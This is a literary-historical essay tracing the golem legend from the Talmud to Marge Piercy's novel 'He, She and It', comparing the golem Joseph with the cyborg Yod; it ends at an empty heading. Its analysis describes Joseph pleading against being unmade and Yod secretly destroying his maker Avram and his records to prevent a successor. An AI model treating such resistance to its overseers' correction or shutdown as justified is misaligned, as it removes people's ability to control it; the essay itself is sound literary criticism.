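# The Golem of Prague in Marge Piercy's "He, She and It"

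## The golem legend before the novel

*He, She and It* (1991), published in Britain as *Body of Glass*, is a science fiction novel by the American writer Marge Piercy. The novel alternates between two stories. In 2059, when giant corporations called multis rule most of the world, a scientist in the free Jewish town of Tikva illegally builds a cyborg named Yod to defend the town. Yod is an artificial person who looks human and combines machine and biological parts. Malkah, who wrote part of his programming, tells him the other story, in which Rabbi Judah Loew makes a man of clay named Joseph to defend the Prague ghetto around 1600.

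Joseph is a golem, which in Jewish tradition means a human figure that someone forms from earth and brings to life with sacred words. Loew was a real person who died in 1609, and Jews know him by the Hebrew title Maharal. The story of his golem is a fairly recent legend. In the oldest stories, golems didn't protect anyone or do any work, and their makers destroyed them for different reasons than the ones familiar from films.

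### Rava's man and the medieval ritual

The word "golem" occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139:16, where it refers to the speaker's unformed body before birth. The later legends grew from a story that does not use the word. It appears in the Talmud, the late antique collection of rabbinic law and lore (Sanhedrin 65b). A rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zera. Zera speaks to the man, gets no reply, concludes that one of the other sages made him, and orders him back to his dust. The passage is twenty-three words long in Aramaic, by the count in The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*. It gives no reason for the making or the order, and nobody blames either rabbi. In an adjacent anecdote, two rabbis study the laws of creation every Sabbath eve, produce a calf and eat it. Both stories support Rava's claim that righteous people could create a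 world if they wished.

Medieval readers connected these feats with the *Sefer Yetzirah* ("Book of Creation"), an obscure early work on the Hebrew letters as the elements of the universe. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, Jewish pietists in Germany treated it as a manual. One of them, Eleazar of Worms, left a recipe, which Sefaria's *Golems, Gender, and Magic* includes in translation. The practitioner purifies himself, dresses in white and must work with one or two companions. They take soil from a mountain where no one has dug, mix it with "living water" and shape a figure. Then they recite permutations of the alphabet over it limb by limb, combining the letters with those of God's name. In other instructions, the participants walk around the figure as if dancing. To undo the work, they walk the opposite way and recite the letters in reverse.

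The early sources do not describe the golem as a servant. Gershom Scholem, the historian who did most to establish the academic study of kabbalah (the Jewish mystical tradition, in which letters and divine names have creative power), found no mention in them of any practical benefit from a golem. In an encyclopedia entry, now the Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, he interpreted the ritual as an ecstatic experience that marked the end of a course of study, with the golem sinking back into the earth once the mystics had shared for a moment in God's way of creating. Moshe Idel, who supplemented the entry for its second edition, found a wider range of recipes and interpretations, including golems that kabbalists pictured in different colours or took as symbols of the divine sphere, but these golems were not servants either.

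A text from the end of the thirteenth century bears more directly on Piercy's subject. Ben Sira and his father, the prophet Jeremiah, study the *Sefer Yetzirah* for three years until a man appears before them with the word *emet*, "truth", on his forehead. Unlike Rava's man, he can talk. He tells them to make no more men, because people would go astray over such a creature as they did in the time of Enosh, Adam's grandson, when tradition holds that idolatry began. The danger he warns of is what people would come to believe about artificial men. He then asks them to unmake him and explains how. They erase the first letter, aleph, which leaves *met*, "dead", and he turns to ashes.

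### The golem of Chelm

Stories of golems who did housework began to circulate among German Jews in the fifteenth century. The most important concerns Elijah of Chelm, a Polish rabbi who died in 1583. Christoph Arnold, a Christian German poet, told it in a letter that the scholar Johann Christoph Wagenseil published in 1674. Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*, identifies this letter as the template for most later versions.

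According to Arnold, Jews made silent men of clay to help in the house after their religious festivals. An amulet with the word *emet* kept the golem alive. It started very small but grew a little each day until it was stronger than the people it served, who then became frightened, removed the aleph and let it die. Rabbi Elijah waited until his golem was so tall that he could no longer easily reach the amulet, and when he finally tried to end its life, it fell on him and crushed him.

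Elijah's descendants told a gentler version of the story, which Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century rabbi, had from his father. In Leiman's translation, in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?* (2007), Elijah saw the golem growing and "feared that the Golem would destroy the universe". He pulled the holy name from its forehead and it crumbled, but in the struggle it scarred his face. Neither account is good evidence about the historical Elijah. Arnold wrote as an outsider a century after the rabbi's death, when Christian authors were already treating golems as proof of Jewish sorcery, and Emden was passing on a family tradition. They differ as moral tales because Arnold's Elijah dies after putting off a precaution that others took routinely, while Emden's acts on a fear before the golem has hurt anyone and escapes with a scar.

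### How the golem came to Prague

No one in Loew's lifetime seems to have connected him with a golem. Leiman, in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, reviewed the evidence offered by believers in the story and found no support for it in Loew's many writings, in the chronicle of his contemporary David Gans or on his gravestone. The first full biography of Loew, by a Prague scholar in 1745, does not mention a golem. Two later omissions are stronger evidence, because the writers were discussing golems. In a sermon of 1780, Yedidiah Weil, who was born in Prague and lived there for many years, listed famous golems, including Elijah's and one by Avigdor Kara, a fifteenth-century Prague rabbi, but did not mention Loew. Saul Berlin, writing in 1784, knew a miracle story about Loew and the emperor Rudolf II, but named a different rabbi when he gave an example of a golem. Leiman suggests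 that people in Prague may have moved the legend from Kara, who was largely forgotten, to Loew, whose books were coming back into print.

Scholem dated the legend's transfer to Loew to the second half of the eighteenth century, which would mean it was initially an oral tradition. It first appeared in print in 1834, in a long footnote about Prague's Altneuschul, or Old-New Synagogue, in Joseph Seligmann Kohn's comic novel *Der jüdische Gil Blas* ("The Jewish Gil Blas"). An anonymous blogger drew attention to the footnote in On the Main Line's *The real new earliest known source in print for the Golem* (2011). Leiman had earlier traced the legend back only to 1836. Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, have since confirmed Kohn's novel as the earliest known source for this and two other well-known legends about Loew.

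Kohn's golem is made of clay and comes to life when a paper bearing God's name is put in its mouth. Loew has one paper for weekdays and another for the Sabbath, and takes the paper out at night. One Friday he forgets. As the congregation sings the psalm that opens the Sabbath, the golem begins to rage and the building sways. The prayers stop, Loew puts the weekday name back in the golem's mouth, and it calms down. Kohn added that Prague's Jews still paused for fifteen minutes at that point in the service. This first Prague golem defends no one, and Loew does not destroy it for its outburst.

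Other Prague writers retold the story over the next decade. In the physician Leopold Weisel's version, from an 1846 collection, Loew is a skilled mechanic and the golem is an automaton. For most of the century, the golem remained a household servant that fetched water and chopped wood.

The golem became a protector later still. In 1893, the Yiddish writer I. L. Peretz published a satirical story in which the golem saves Prague's Jews from a massacre. They then beg their rabbi to stop it, because otherwise no Gentiles will be left to heat their ovens on the Sabbath. The Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems* presents the story as mocking Jews who had grown used to having no power. But the golem who foils the blood libel, the false charge that Jews murder Christians to use their blood in rituals, comes from *Nifla'ot Maharal* ("The Wonders of the Maharal"), a Hebrew book by the Polish rabbi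 Yudl Rosenberg.

Scholars date that book to either 1908 or 1909. Gelbin gives 1908, as does the National Library of Israel's *Elementary, My Dear Golem*, which puts the first Yiddish translation in 1909. Leiman (2004), in *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London*, reproduced the title pages of Rosenberg's books on Loew and dates the first edition to Piotrków, 1909. His is the most careful bibliographical work on Rosenberg, and 1909 is the better date. (A Hebrew year straddles two civil ones, which may account for the confusion.)

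Rosenberg claimed that he was only the publisher and that the author was Loew's son-in-law Isaac Katz, whose manuscript had lain for three hundred years in the royal library at Metz. He even printed a bill of sale for the manuscript, but no such library existed. Within about six months, a reader named Emanuel Eckstein had noticed the historical errors and named Rosenberg as the author, though many people continued to take the book for old folklore. Rosenberg was fond of detective stories, and in 1913 he took almost the whole plot of another Loew adventure from Arthur Conan Doyle.

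In Rosenberg's book, as summarised by Mindy Aloff in The Forward's *A Lost Original Springs Up Anew*, Loew and two assistants make the golem at four one morning in 1580. They call him Yossele, a pet form of Joseph. He has unusual strength, sight and hearing, and understands direct orders, but cannot speak. By day he passes for an ordinary synagogue attendant. He helps Loew uncover repeated plots by a priest, Thaddeus, to frame the Jews for murder, and Loew brings in the authorities to punish the culprits. Yossele never kills anyone. Leiman found no evidence that the historical Loew ever fought a blood libel, but Rosenberg's readers had lived through such accusations in the 1890s, including a notorious case not far from Prague.

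About a decade later, Chaim Bloch reworked Rosenberg's book in German without crediting him and, like Rosenberg, presented the story as genuine folklore. The two versions spread the story of the golem as protector of the ghetto around the world. Piercy's Prague plot follows the same outline and gives the golem the same name.

### Two endings

By the twentieth century, writers who took up the legend could choose between two endings. In one, the golem gets out of control and its maker has to stop it. The Chelm story ends this way, as does Scholem's summary of the Prague legend. Paul Wegener's silent film *The Golem* (1920) and H. Leivick's Yiddish play of 1921 made the rampage famous. The essay in *The New Atlantis* credits such works, together with Jacob Grimm's 1808 retelling of the Chelm story, with adding the runaway golem to a Prague tale that had barely hinted at it. That description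 fits Rosenberg's and Bloch's versions, but it fits the Prague tradition as a whole less well, because Kohn's golem was already shaking the synagogue in 1834.

In Rosenberg's ending, King Rudolf bans trials for blood libel, so the golem, Yossele, has nothing left to do. In 1590 Loew and his assistants reverse the ritual that created him, Yossele dies, and they hide his body in the synagogue attic.

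A rabbi who destroys a rampaging golem is preventing harm, and one can fault him only for making it or for watching it badly. If he instead retires an obedient golem after ten years of service, he has no emergency to justify the act. He must believe either that the golem has no claim on him or that something else outweighs that claim. Rosenberg could pass over this difficulty because Yossele is mute and does not object. A novelist who lets her golem speak has to write the objection and decide whether the rabbi has an answer.

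### A golem in the minyan

Rabbis discussed the golem's status under halakha, or Jewish religious law, long before novelists wrote about it. Around the turn of the eighteenth century, Zevi Ashkenazi asked in *Chakham Tzvi 93* whether a man made using the *Sefer Yetzirah* could count toward a minyan, the quorum of ten Jews needed for communal prayer. Ashkenazi, the father of Jacob Emden, cited the golem of his ancestor Elijah of Chelm alongside the man made by Rava.

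He began with an argument on each side. Certain prayers require a quorum of ten because of a verse in which God is to be sanctified "within the children of Israel" (Leviticus 22:32), and a golem has no parents. Yet the Talmud also teaches that whoever raises an orphan counts as the orphan's parent. For example, the Bible calls five boys the sons of Michal, King Saul's daughter, because she raised them, though her sister bore them. By that reasoning, a golem might count as the child of the righteous man who made it, and therefore as one of the children of Israel.

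Ashkenazi concluded that a golem cannot count toward a minyan, because Rabbi Zera had told Rava's man to return to his dust. Ashkenazi reasoned that Zera had killed the creature, but he did not think this was bloodshed. Genesis 9:6 demands the life of anyone who sheds human blood and adds that the penalty shall come "by a human". The Hebrew for "by a human" can also mean "in a human", and on that reading the verse protects only a human being who took shape inside another, as a fetus does in the womb, which Rava's man had not. But even without a ban on killing it, Ashkenazi argued, Zera should not have removed from the world something that had a use. Completing a minyan would have been a use, so Ashkenazi inferred from Zera's destruction of the creature that a golem could not do so.

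The argument depends heavily on the assumption that Zera acted correctly, but the Talmud offers no defence of what he did. Ashkenazi's test for murder is also based on birth rather than speech or reason, so it would not protect even a golem that could talk and reason, a consequence he did not pursue. One might expect such a golem to have a stronger claim, since many authorities explained the golem's silence by its lack of a rational soul. Under Ashkenazi's argument, a golem is protected only while it is useful, and Yossele's work was done by 1590. Emden agreed with his father about the minyan. According to an account quoted in Halpern's *Of Monsters and Minyans*, the responsum has in recent decades become a common starting point for Jewish legal discussion of clones, robots and artificial intelligence. In Piercy's novel, the people of Tikva also argue over whether Yod belongs to the community.

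### From clay to computers

The comparison between golems and machines is older than the computer. Karel Čapek, the Czech playwright whose *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", called his robot "the Golem made flesh by mass production". In 1964 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), titled a book *God and Golem, Inc.*, though the golem plays a tiny part in it. Wiener mostly used other stories, such as "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw", to illustrate the trouble between people and their machines.

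Scholem took the comparison further a year later. The Weizmann Institute in Rehovot had replaced Israel's first computer, the WEIZAC, with a faster one that could plot ocean tides and worked to nineteen decimal places, according to JTA's *Weizmann Institute Constructs Electronic Computer of Great Speed*. Scholem proposed naming the new computer "Golem Aleph". Chaim Pekeris, who led the project, agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain his choice. Scholem gave a half-joking speech there on 17 June 1965, which the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal’s Robot* describes in detail.

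Both golems, Scholem said, ran on combinations of a few basic signs. Loew had needed the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet, while the computer needed only 0 and 1, a simplification Scholem thought the old kabbalists would have welcomed. The old golem got its energy from the name of God and the computer from electricity. The old golem had grown, but he expected computers to shrink. He doubted that the golem of Prague could correct its mistakes, whereas the new one seemed able "to learn and to improve himself", and he congratulated the modern kabbalists on that. In the version of the legend he told that day, the golem runs wild on a Friday evening and Loew tears the name from its mouth. He closed with a request to the computer and its builder: "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world."

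## Joseph's story, from his making to his return to clay

Piercy had wanted to write about the golem ever since her grandmother Hannah told her about it. In the Jewish Women's Archive's *An Interview with Marge Piercy* (2017), she said she found a way to do it when she linked the golem with artificial intelligence. She read almost every golem story she could find, along with books by and about the historical Loew. She had been in Prague in 1968 and went back while writing the novel. In her acknowledgments, she thanks Jirina Sedinova of the State Jewish Museum in Prague for sharing her research. She also credits Scholem, "even more" Idel, and the French scholar André Neher, whose work informed her understanding of Loew. She adds that her interpretations are her own.

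Some of the plot set in the future began with another writer's abandoned novel. Around 1965 the activist Arthur Waskow showed colleagues, including Piercy, about fifty pages in which a nuclear attack destroys Jerusalem and Jews found an independent commonwealth in New England. In The Shalom Center's *Marge Piercy*, Waskow recalls Piercy telling him over dinner many years later that his idea had been the seed of *He, She and It*.

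The Prague story takes up about one chapter in three, as Deighton noted in *Body of Glass by Marge Piercy* (2019). It begins in chapter 3 and ends in chapter 45, where, according to the study guide SuperSummary's *He, She and It*, Loew returns Joseph to clay. In a review on the *He, She And It* page of Marge Piercy's website, Danny Yee called this strand "both simpler and bleaker" than the main one.

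### Loew's vision

In chapter 3 of Piercy's *He, She and It*, Malkah admits that most scholars find no basis for the legend in Loew's life, but she tells it anyway. She points to the golem recipes that Idel found, and where records are missing she relies on stories from her family, which counts Loew as an ancestor. For example, the emperor Rudolf II received Loew in 1592, but nobody wrote down what they discussed. In the family's version, Rudolf hides behind a curtain while a courtier asks his questions, then loses patience and comes out to ask about astrology. Loew gives him the excuse he wants to ignore a horoscope.

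By the family's count, Loew is eighty-one in the winter of 1599. He has recently returned to Prague as chief rabbi, and he is mourning his only son. The city's Jews live in a walled ghetto, wear a yellow badge and pay a yearly tax for the right to live. Every Day of Atonement, Loew recites an elegy for three thousand Jews whom a mob killed there in an earlier attack. Afterwards, a court official blamed the Jews themselves for the riot and made them pay five tons of silver. (The elegy's author, Avigdor Kara, is the rabbi whom an older Prague tradition credited with a golem of his own.)

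The new threat is Thaddeus, a Dominican priest who has come from the Spanish Inquisition and shares his name with the villain of Rosenberg's book. Loew has to debate him in public. A Jew who wins such a debate invites revenge, but Loew thinks it would be a sin to lose on purpose. He aims for a draw and gets it by luring Thaddeus into ever finer arguments about quotations and translations until the crowd starts to drift away. Thaddeus sees the trick too late and is furious. Mobs often attack the ghetto at Easter, which is approaching, and the blood libel has made the season even more dangerous.

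Loew prays and fasts. On the seventh day he falls asleep at his desk and dreams that he is in the Jewish cemetery, where people are hurriedly digging graves. A hand of light writes "golem" on the wall of the Pinkas synagogue, and a voice orders him to make one and save his people. Earlier in the chapter, Malkah describes this synagogue as she knew it in 2008, with the names of 77,397 Jews who died in the Nazi death camps covering its inner walls.

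Malkah explains that holy men of the past made golems as a mystical exercise or, occasionally, to run messages and clean the house. She compares the household golems, which were mute and stupid, to the robots of her own time. SF Encyclopedia describes Piercy as retelling the legend "to enforce an analogy between the Golem and robots", but in this chapter the analogy covers only the older golems. Loew believes that he must make "a one-man army", a golem who can fight, police and save people, and that Joseph therefore needs intelligence and speech.

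Loew hesitates for a week. The authorities could torture him as a sorcerer if they found out. Making a human being would also mean taking over God's role, which would endanger his soul and the world. And he cannot tell whether the vision came from God or from his own wish to prove himself as holy and powerful as earlier makers of golems. When the chapter ends, he is still lying awake, waiting for a further sign. His doubts are serious, but they concern himself, his God and the people he might harm or save. He does not ask what an intelligent golem might want for himself, or what would become of him once the danger passed.

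### Joseph's work in the ghetto

Malkah describes the making of Joseph as an ecstatic experience. In a passage that Contemplative Inquiry's *Word Power* quotes, Loew chants combinations of letters and vowels, the hidden name of God, and sacred numbers. His hands shine blue-white, his hair stands up and his eyes turn silver. He briefly knows more than he ever has, and more than he will five minutes later. Scholem saw a similar ecstasy in the medieval golem ritual, but Loew intends his golem to last. Loew wakes up exhausted and has to clothe and hide an alarmingly large man.

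Loew gives Joseph the same cover that Yossele has in Rosenberg's book, making him a *shamash*, or synagogue helper, with orders to keep quiet and attend to his duties. According to SuperSummary, Joseph needs strict instructions, but he learns quickly and everyday life in the streets fascinates him. When Thaddeus begins preaching to large crowds about the dangers of the Jews, Loew sends Joseph out to patrol at night. Joseph becomes the ghetto's unofficial policeman, and people thank him in the street.

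He also asks many questions whose answers have no obvious use to a guard. Molly Templeton quotes a long list of them in an essay for Reactor. Joseph wonders why parents love their children, what the blind see, why men gamble when they lose more than they win, and what it means to mourn. He asks, "Why do people make promises and then break them?" Templeton observes that a child would not ask these questions.

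One April night, rowdy knights break into the ghetto and harass Chava, a midwife. Joseph kills them all. The next day, he makes up the minyan at prayers. Kluchin, in *The Cyborg and the Golem*, notes that Joseph regards himself as a man and a Jew, and that his body cannot take in non-kosher food. She describes him as struggling with being a moral and emotional man whose makers expect a weapon. Those two days show the difficulty, since he kills the knights one night and joins the congregation the next day, and nobody has told him how to reconcile the two roles.

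### Chava

Chava, Loew's granddaughter, is a highly educated midwife who keeps turning down offers of marriage. Deighton calls her a "would-be independent woman" and thinks Malkah sees herself in her. Chava teaches Joseph to read and write, which is well beyond what a night watchman needs. Piercy's golem thus learns to use letters himself, the material from which kabbalists made golems.

Joseph falls in love with Chava. After the battle for the ghetto, she puts off another suitor by hinting that there is "someone else", by which she privately means herself. People gossip about who the lover might be and eventually settle on Joseph, who hears the rumour and begins to hope. Loew hears it too and leaves his sickbed to question her. Exasperated, Chava tells him she knows that Joseph is a golem and that she loves him only as a friend, and Loew believes her.

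Chava knows what Joseph is and still treats him as someone to teach and care for. Rhonda Knight, an English professor whose teaching notes appear alongside McCarn's *WoGF Review*, argues that Loew regards his golem as a tool he can sacrifice, while other characters see a human being. Loew's conversation with Chava partly supports this reading, since he asks his granddaughter about her feelings but does not seem to go on to ask Joseph about his.

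### The battle at the gates

The attack in chapter 39, "The Battle at the Gates", grows out of a Good Friday procession. Beforehand, Joseph asks Loew whether his prayers are as strong as Joseph's fists. Loew replies sadly that prayer strengthens the heart and mind but cannot stop a single leaf from falling, though he will pray anyway. This is a considerable admission from a man who has brought clay to life with sacred words, and it explains why he needed Joseph.

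Thaddeus and his mob bring a battering ram. As it pounds the gates, Loew leads the people in song. The gates give way, but a barricade stands behind them. Joseph seizes the ram and swings it like a club, while residents throw rocks from above. He recognises some of the attackers from the taverns. He crushes their leader's skull, leads the defenders into the fighting and kills a group of musketeers, though they shoot him. The defenders drive the mob back, but 53 Jews are killed and around 70 wounded. Chava treats Joseph's wounds, and he then starts repairing the gates.

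Waskow's review presents the golem legend as a wish-fulfilment fantasy in which powerless medieval Jews could defend themselves, though the protecting golem is a much later figure whom Rosenberg helped invent. In Piercy's novel, the community must bury its dead and also pay for the Christians it killed, and Loew goes to the palace to discuss the reparations. The fine after the earlier massacre had followed the same logic. Contemplative Inquiry fairly observes that the ghetto survives but the conditions that endangered it remain.

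Joseph is now a hero, and women make advances to him. He has done what Loew made him to do.

### The unmaking

Loew decides to unmake Joseph in chapter 45, "The Return of Joseph". He dreams that the Angel of Death offers him a list of everyone in the community who will die in the coming year. He refuses it and wakes with foreboding. His health has been failing, and it occurs to him that Joseph might outlive him by hundreds of years. Meanwhile, the emperor has arranged for Thaddeus to be removed from Prague. At breakfast, Loew notices Joseph gazing longingly at Chava.

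Loew sends for his son-in-law Itzak Cohen (the Isaac Katz whom Rosenberg passed off as the author of his own book) and Yakov Sassoon, a favourite disciple. He says he is raising the matter of Joseph's future because Joseph has fulfilled his mission. He decides to unmake Joseph but leave the body intact, in case future generations need it.

The next day, Joseph worries that he has displeased Loew. Curious to see more of Prague, he goes for a walk, but he weakens as he gets farther from the bridge and regains his strength only inside the ghetto. When he reports back, Loew gives him a task in the attic. The three men go up with him, and Loew tells him to lie down.

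Joseph protests and tries to resist, but his body will not do what he wants. He pleads for his life and for his right to a human existence, but Loew goes on chanting. Joseph's features gradually disappear until his face is like a rock. The men agree on a story to explain his absence and lock the attic door behind them.

The mission is a weak reason for returning Joseph to clay. Rosenberg's emperor at least ended blood libel trials, whereas Piercy's has only removed one priest. Malkah has already told Yod in chapter 3 that the Thirty Years' War will soon sweep through the region. Even Loew, who cannot know that, expects the Jews may need a golem again, since he would otherwise have no reason to keep the body.

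Loew's fear of what Joseph might do after Loew dies is harder to dismiss. Joseph has killed many people, and he may have nobody to obey once Loew is gone. A cautious maker could reasonably refuse to leave such a being to his grandchildren. But Joseph has so far done nothing to justify the fear. His unrequited love for Chava does not strengthen the case against him, because she has given Loew no reason to think he has behaved badly towards her.

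The way Loew returns Joseph to clay is also hard to defend. Piercy introduces Loew in chapter 3 as almost the only man of his time who believes that people have a right to express any opinion. Yet he decides Joseph's fate with two colleagues, gets him upstairs by giving him a job, and hears his side only after the ritual has begun.

### Whether Joseph escapes control

Loew built Joseph to fight, and Joseph kills in two episodes. Both times, the attackers have already broken into the ghetto, and nothing in either episode suggests that he turns on the people he protects. Contemplative Inquiry nevertheless attributes to him an "inbuilt tendency to violence", and readers who know the golem from films may expect him to run wild.

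The killing of the knights is the best evidence of a fault in Joseph. Rosenberg's Yossele never kills anyone, and a guard of Joseph's strength could perhaps have thrown the men out. The killings also endangered a community that had once paid a fine for its own massacre. Still, Joseph was on patrol, and he stopped an assault. If he used too much force, the way Loew designed and instructed him can explain it. Loew made a one-man army poorly suited to handling drunks, and he can hardly call the killings rebellion if he didn't foresee this problem.

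Joseph's other departures from his role are of a different kind. His questions go beyond his duties, but he asks them while carrying out his orders. He learns to read, which a guard doesn't need to do, but he guards no less well for it. His hopes of winning Chava break no command, since Loew seems never to have thought of giving one about this. On his last day he goes exploring out of curiosity, perhaps the clearest sign that he now has purposes of his own. He comes back of his own accord, and he is too weak outside the ghetto to have gone far anyway.

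Joseph clearly refuses an order only once, in the attic, and Loew still makes his body lie down against his will. Templeton remarks that Joseph, unlike Yod, never received the capacity to change himself. Joseph develops a will of his own and can learn and want new things, but he has no power over the part of him that obeys, so he never escapes Loew's control.

### The ending Piercy chose

The legend has two endings, and Piercy uses the one in which the golem has "served its purpose", in the words of the Jewish Review of Books. She follows Rosenberg closely, down to the two assistants and the attic. Loew brings Joseph to life and returns him to clay by chanting, and neither a scroll in the mouth nor a letter on the forehead seems to play any part.

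Piercy's main change is to give the golem a voice and let him use it to ask for his life. In the thirteenth-century story, the man whom Ben Sira and Jeremiah made could also speak, but he asked them to unmake him. Cynthia Ozick had already written a golem's plea for life in *Puttermesser and Xanthippe* (1982), in which a mute golem begins to speak at the last moment and begs her maker, the mayor of New York, not to destroy her. By then, Xanthippe's appetites have wrecked the mayor's administration, so the mayor has the excuse of an emergency. Piercy combined the plea with Rosenberg's obedient golem, and her Loew has no such excuse.

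The reasoning of Zevi Ashkenazi, who lived a century later, would not have justified the Maharal in destroying Joseph either. Ashkenazi reasoned that a golem who could complete a minyan would be too useful to destroy, and Joseph has completed one.

Contemplative Inquiry describes Joseph as going back to sleep rather than being destroyed. Loew may have found some comfort in that distinction, though it depends on someone being able to wake Joseph. Loew dies a short time later, and his wife dies soon after him. Chava sets out for the land of Israel in old age but never arrives. The clay stays in the attic, and for centuries nobody knows how to bring it back to life. Malkah, telling the story in 2059, believes that someone now knows how.

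## Yod's story and the case against making a conscious weapon

Malkah tells Joseph's story to Yod, a cyborg built for the same job. Yod's chief maker is Avram Stein, a scientist in Tikva. Avram works in secret because the law has forbidden robots in human form since a disaster called the cyber-riots. He names each cyborg after a letter of the Hebrew alphabet. He made the first, Alef, fifteen years before the main story begins, and Yod is the tenth.

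### Avram's tenth attempt

Yod calls the nine earlier cyborgs his brothers. According to Wolf's (2013) Vienna master's thesis, *Vom Versuch, eine_n Golem zu lieben* ("On the Attempt to Love a Golem"), Avram found defects in all of them and destroyed all but one. The survivor, Gimel, works as a dull servant without consciousness. Molly Templeton writes in Reactor that some of the others were too stupid to be useful and some were terribly violent, because the shock of suddenly becoming conscious was too much for them. A 1991 Kirkus review of the novel gives this violence as Avram's reason for bringing in Malkah.

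Malkah built a delay into Yod's awareness so that not everything would reach him at once. She also gave him the ability to change himself, a liking for new things and a need for friendship and sexual intimacy. Templeton thinks the delay was decisive, but in a passage that Wolf quotes, Yod remembers waking to a searing pain and screaming as temperatures, trajectories, definitions, world history and forty languages rushed in together. By Wolf's account, he needed eighteen months to come to terms with this before he could engage with the world around him with any discernment.

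Malkah's changes did not make Yod gentle. He tears out a rose that has pricked him, and he kills an organ thief who is after Shira, Malkah's granddaughter. He says that defending people "was highly pleasurable". Wolf counts this pleasure among the inner mechanisms that tie Yod to his task. Avram has added a cruder one, a device that will destroy Yod if he fails in his duty to defend the town.

In chapter 3 of Piercy's novel, Malkah compares herself to the woman on the Tarot card Strength, who tames a lion. She had been teaching Yod to temper his violence "with human connection", partly by seducing him. Avram then forbade her to see Yod, leaving the work unfinished.

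Shira takes over when Avram hires her to teach Yod to pass as human. At first she calls him "it". They rehearse everyday encounters while she explains idioms and the reasons for social rules, though some of the rules turn out to be hard to defend. He becomes less literal and better at reading people. In time they become lovers.

### Yod's last mission

Shira used to work for Yakamura-Stichen, or Y-S, one of the multis. Y-S awarded custody of her small son to her former husband, and she eventually discovers that it did so to force her to hand over information about the cyborg. Y-S also attacks Malkah inside the computer network, where an attack on a person's projected self can kill, and Yod saves her. Later he helps Shira recover her son and kills the boy's father in the process. Y-S then demands Yod himself.

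Avram agrees to send Yod to blow himself up among the multi's representatives, and expects to build a replacement. Yod carries out the mission, but he has arranged for the laboratory to explode at the same moment, which kills Avram and destroys his records. Yod spares Malkah and Shira, his other two makers. Wolf explains that Yod trusts them to respect his wish that nobody build an eleventh cyborg.

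Piercy puts this directly after Joseph's end. The two chapters after "The Return of Joseph" are "The Task of Samson" and "Yod Communicates". In the Bible, Samson pulls down a temple on himself and his enemies. Readers therefore come to Avram's plan having just seen Joseph plead in vain with Loew, his maker, in the attic.

### What the golem story does for Yod

Malkah leaves the story for Yod in the Base, Tikva's computer system, because Avram can't stop them communicating there. She calls Yod "my own little Golem", and among other things she gives him an ancestor, which he feels he lacks. He envies Malkah for being part of history, and when he asks what led to him, he can list only "Legends, theories, comic books. All my destroyed brother machines." Joseph, the golem in her story, at least had the same kind of life.

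Arthur Waskow's 1992 review, now on The Shalom Center's website, argues that the story affects Yod at a level quite different from programming, one that seems to involve free will. After hearing it, Yod takes on both the triumph and the tragedy of carrying the golem's existence further. Templeton, writing in Reactor, takes nearly the opposite view and calls the story "a key piece of programming", as much a part of Yod as Malkah's technical work. She reads its message as a warning about living at the mercy of one's creator, from which Yod is meant to learn from the mistakes of his predecessors.

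Some of this disagreement is about what "programming" means. Templeton thinks stories program everybody. Shira, for example, grew up believing that the women of her family always gave their children to their own mothers to raise, but Malkah later admitted that she had made this up. If programming includes whatever shapes a person, it doesn't rule out free will. Templeton also says that Yod controls his own story.

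The readings still differ over how much of Yod's conduct to credit to Malkah. Templeton's reading fits Malkah's motives well, because she had lost access to Yod halfway through taming him and telling him a story was a way to continue. But the story is strange as instruction, because Malkah also uses it to examine her conscience in front of the person she made. She confesses that she does not know how far she is "guilty of great folly and overweening ambition" for her part in making him. She identifies with Loew's hesitation, having spent two years on a secret project of her own, and warns that a mind that conceives of something possible will want to do it whatever the consequences. Her telling gives Yod grounds for judging his makers and leaves the judgement to him.

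Waskow's reading better explains what Yod does next. Joseph pleads with Loew and never attacks him, so Yod is not copying Joseph when he kills Avram, and nothing suggests that Malkah wanted Avram dead. Yod's destruction of Avram's records is more closely linked to Joseph's story. Loew preserves Joseph's body in case a later generation needs it, and the records would serve the same purpose. Yod may have learned from the story to destroy them, but the order of the chapters can only suggest this, since he could already have learned it from the destruction of his eight brothers.

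### Joseph and Yod compared

| | Joseph | Yod |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To protect the Prague ghetto from mobs and the blood libel | To protect Tikva from the multis |
| Consent | Nobody asks him, and his body obeys Loew against his will | Nobody asks him, and Avram can destroy him if he refuses |
| Education | Chava teaches him to read and write, and he learns from life in the streets | Malkah programs him and tells him about Joseph, and Shira teaches him how people behave |
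| Love | He loves Chava, who wants only his friendship | He loves Shira, who loves him too |
| Standing in the community | A popular hero who prays in the minyan while hiding what he is | A member of the minyan who applies for citizenship |
| Who ends his life | Loew, with two assistants | Yod, on a mission that Avram ordered |
| Why | His work is done, and Loew fears what he may do later | To strike at Y-S and to prevent another cyborg |

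Yod and Joseph have the same purpose and had equally little say in it. Yod has more freedom in how he responds, because he can alter his own programs and Joseph cannot. Avram chose Yod's final mission, and the device left Yod no safe way to decline it, so Wolf is too generous in calling his death self-determined. Yod decided only who and what else would be destroyed. He also gave Avram no more of a hearing than Loew gave Joseph.

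Love also complicates the comparison between Joseph and Yod. Nobody planned for Joseph to fall in love with Chava, whereas Yod was designed to need intimacy. Malkah, who designed that need, was his first lover. His feelings for Shira may still be his own. He tells her that his emotions are mostly reactions but "grow stronger with use", as is true of many human attachments.

The people of Tikva disagree about Yod's place in the synagogue and about his citizenship. Avram dislikes Yod attending services, but the congregation supports it, and Yod has been part of the minyan for some time when the town council considers making him a citizen. (Ashkenazi ruled that a golem could not be counted in a minyan.) Some of the ideas in the service puzzle Yod, but praying as people have for three thousand years sometimes makes him feel at home. The council sends him questions about his body and mind, including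 whether he considers himself a Jew. He has already told Malkah that Judaism "insists on deed rather than on being", so he can keep the commandments as well as anyone born to them.

It's a good argument, and it would have helped Joseph too. But it secures Yod only a place at prayers, which is much less than a right to live. Wolf describes Yod's religion as a protective cloak that others cannot easily take from him. It protects him from Avram's attempts to keep him out of the synagogue, but Avram can still send him to die, and the people of Tikva, who are prepared to pray with Yod and debate his rights, do not stop it.

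### The argument against making a conscious weapon

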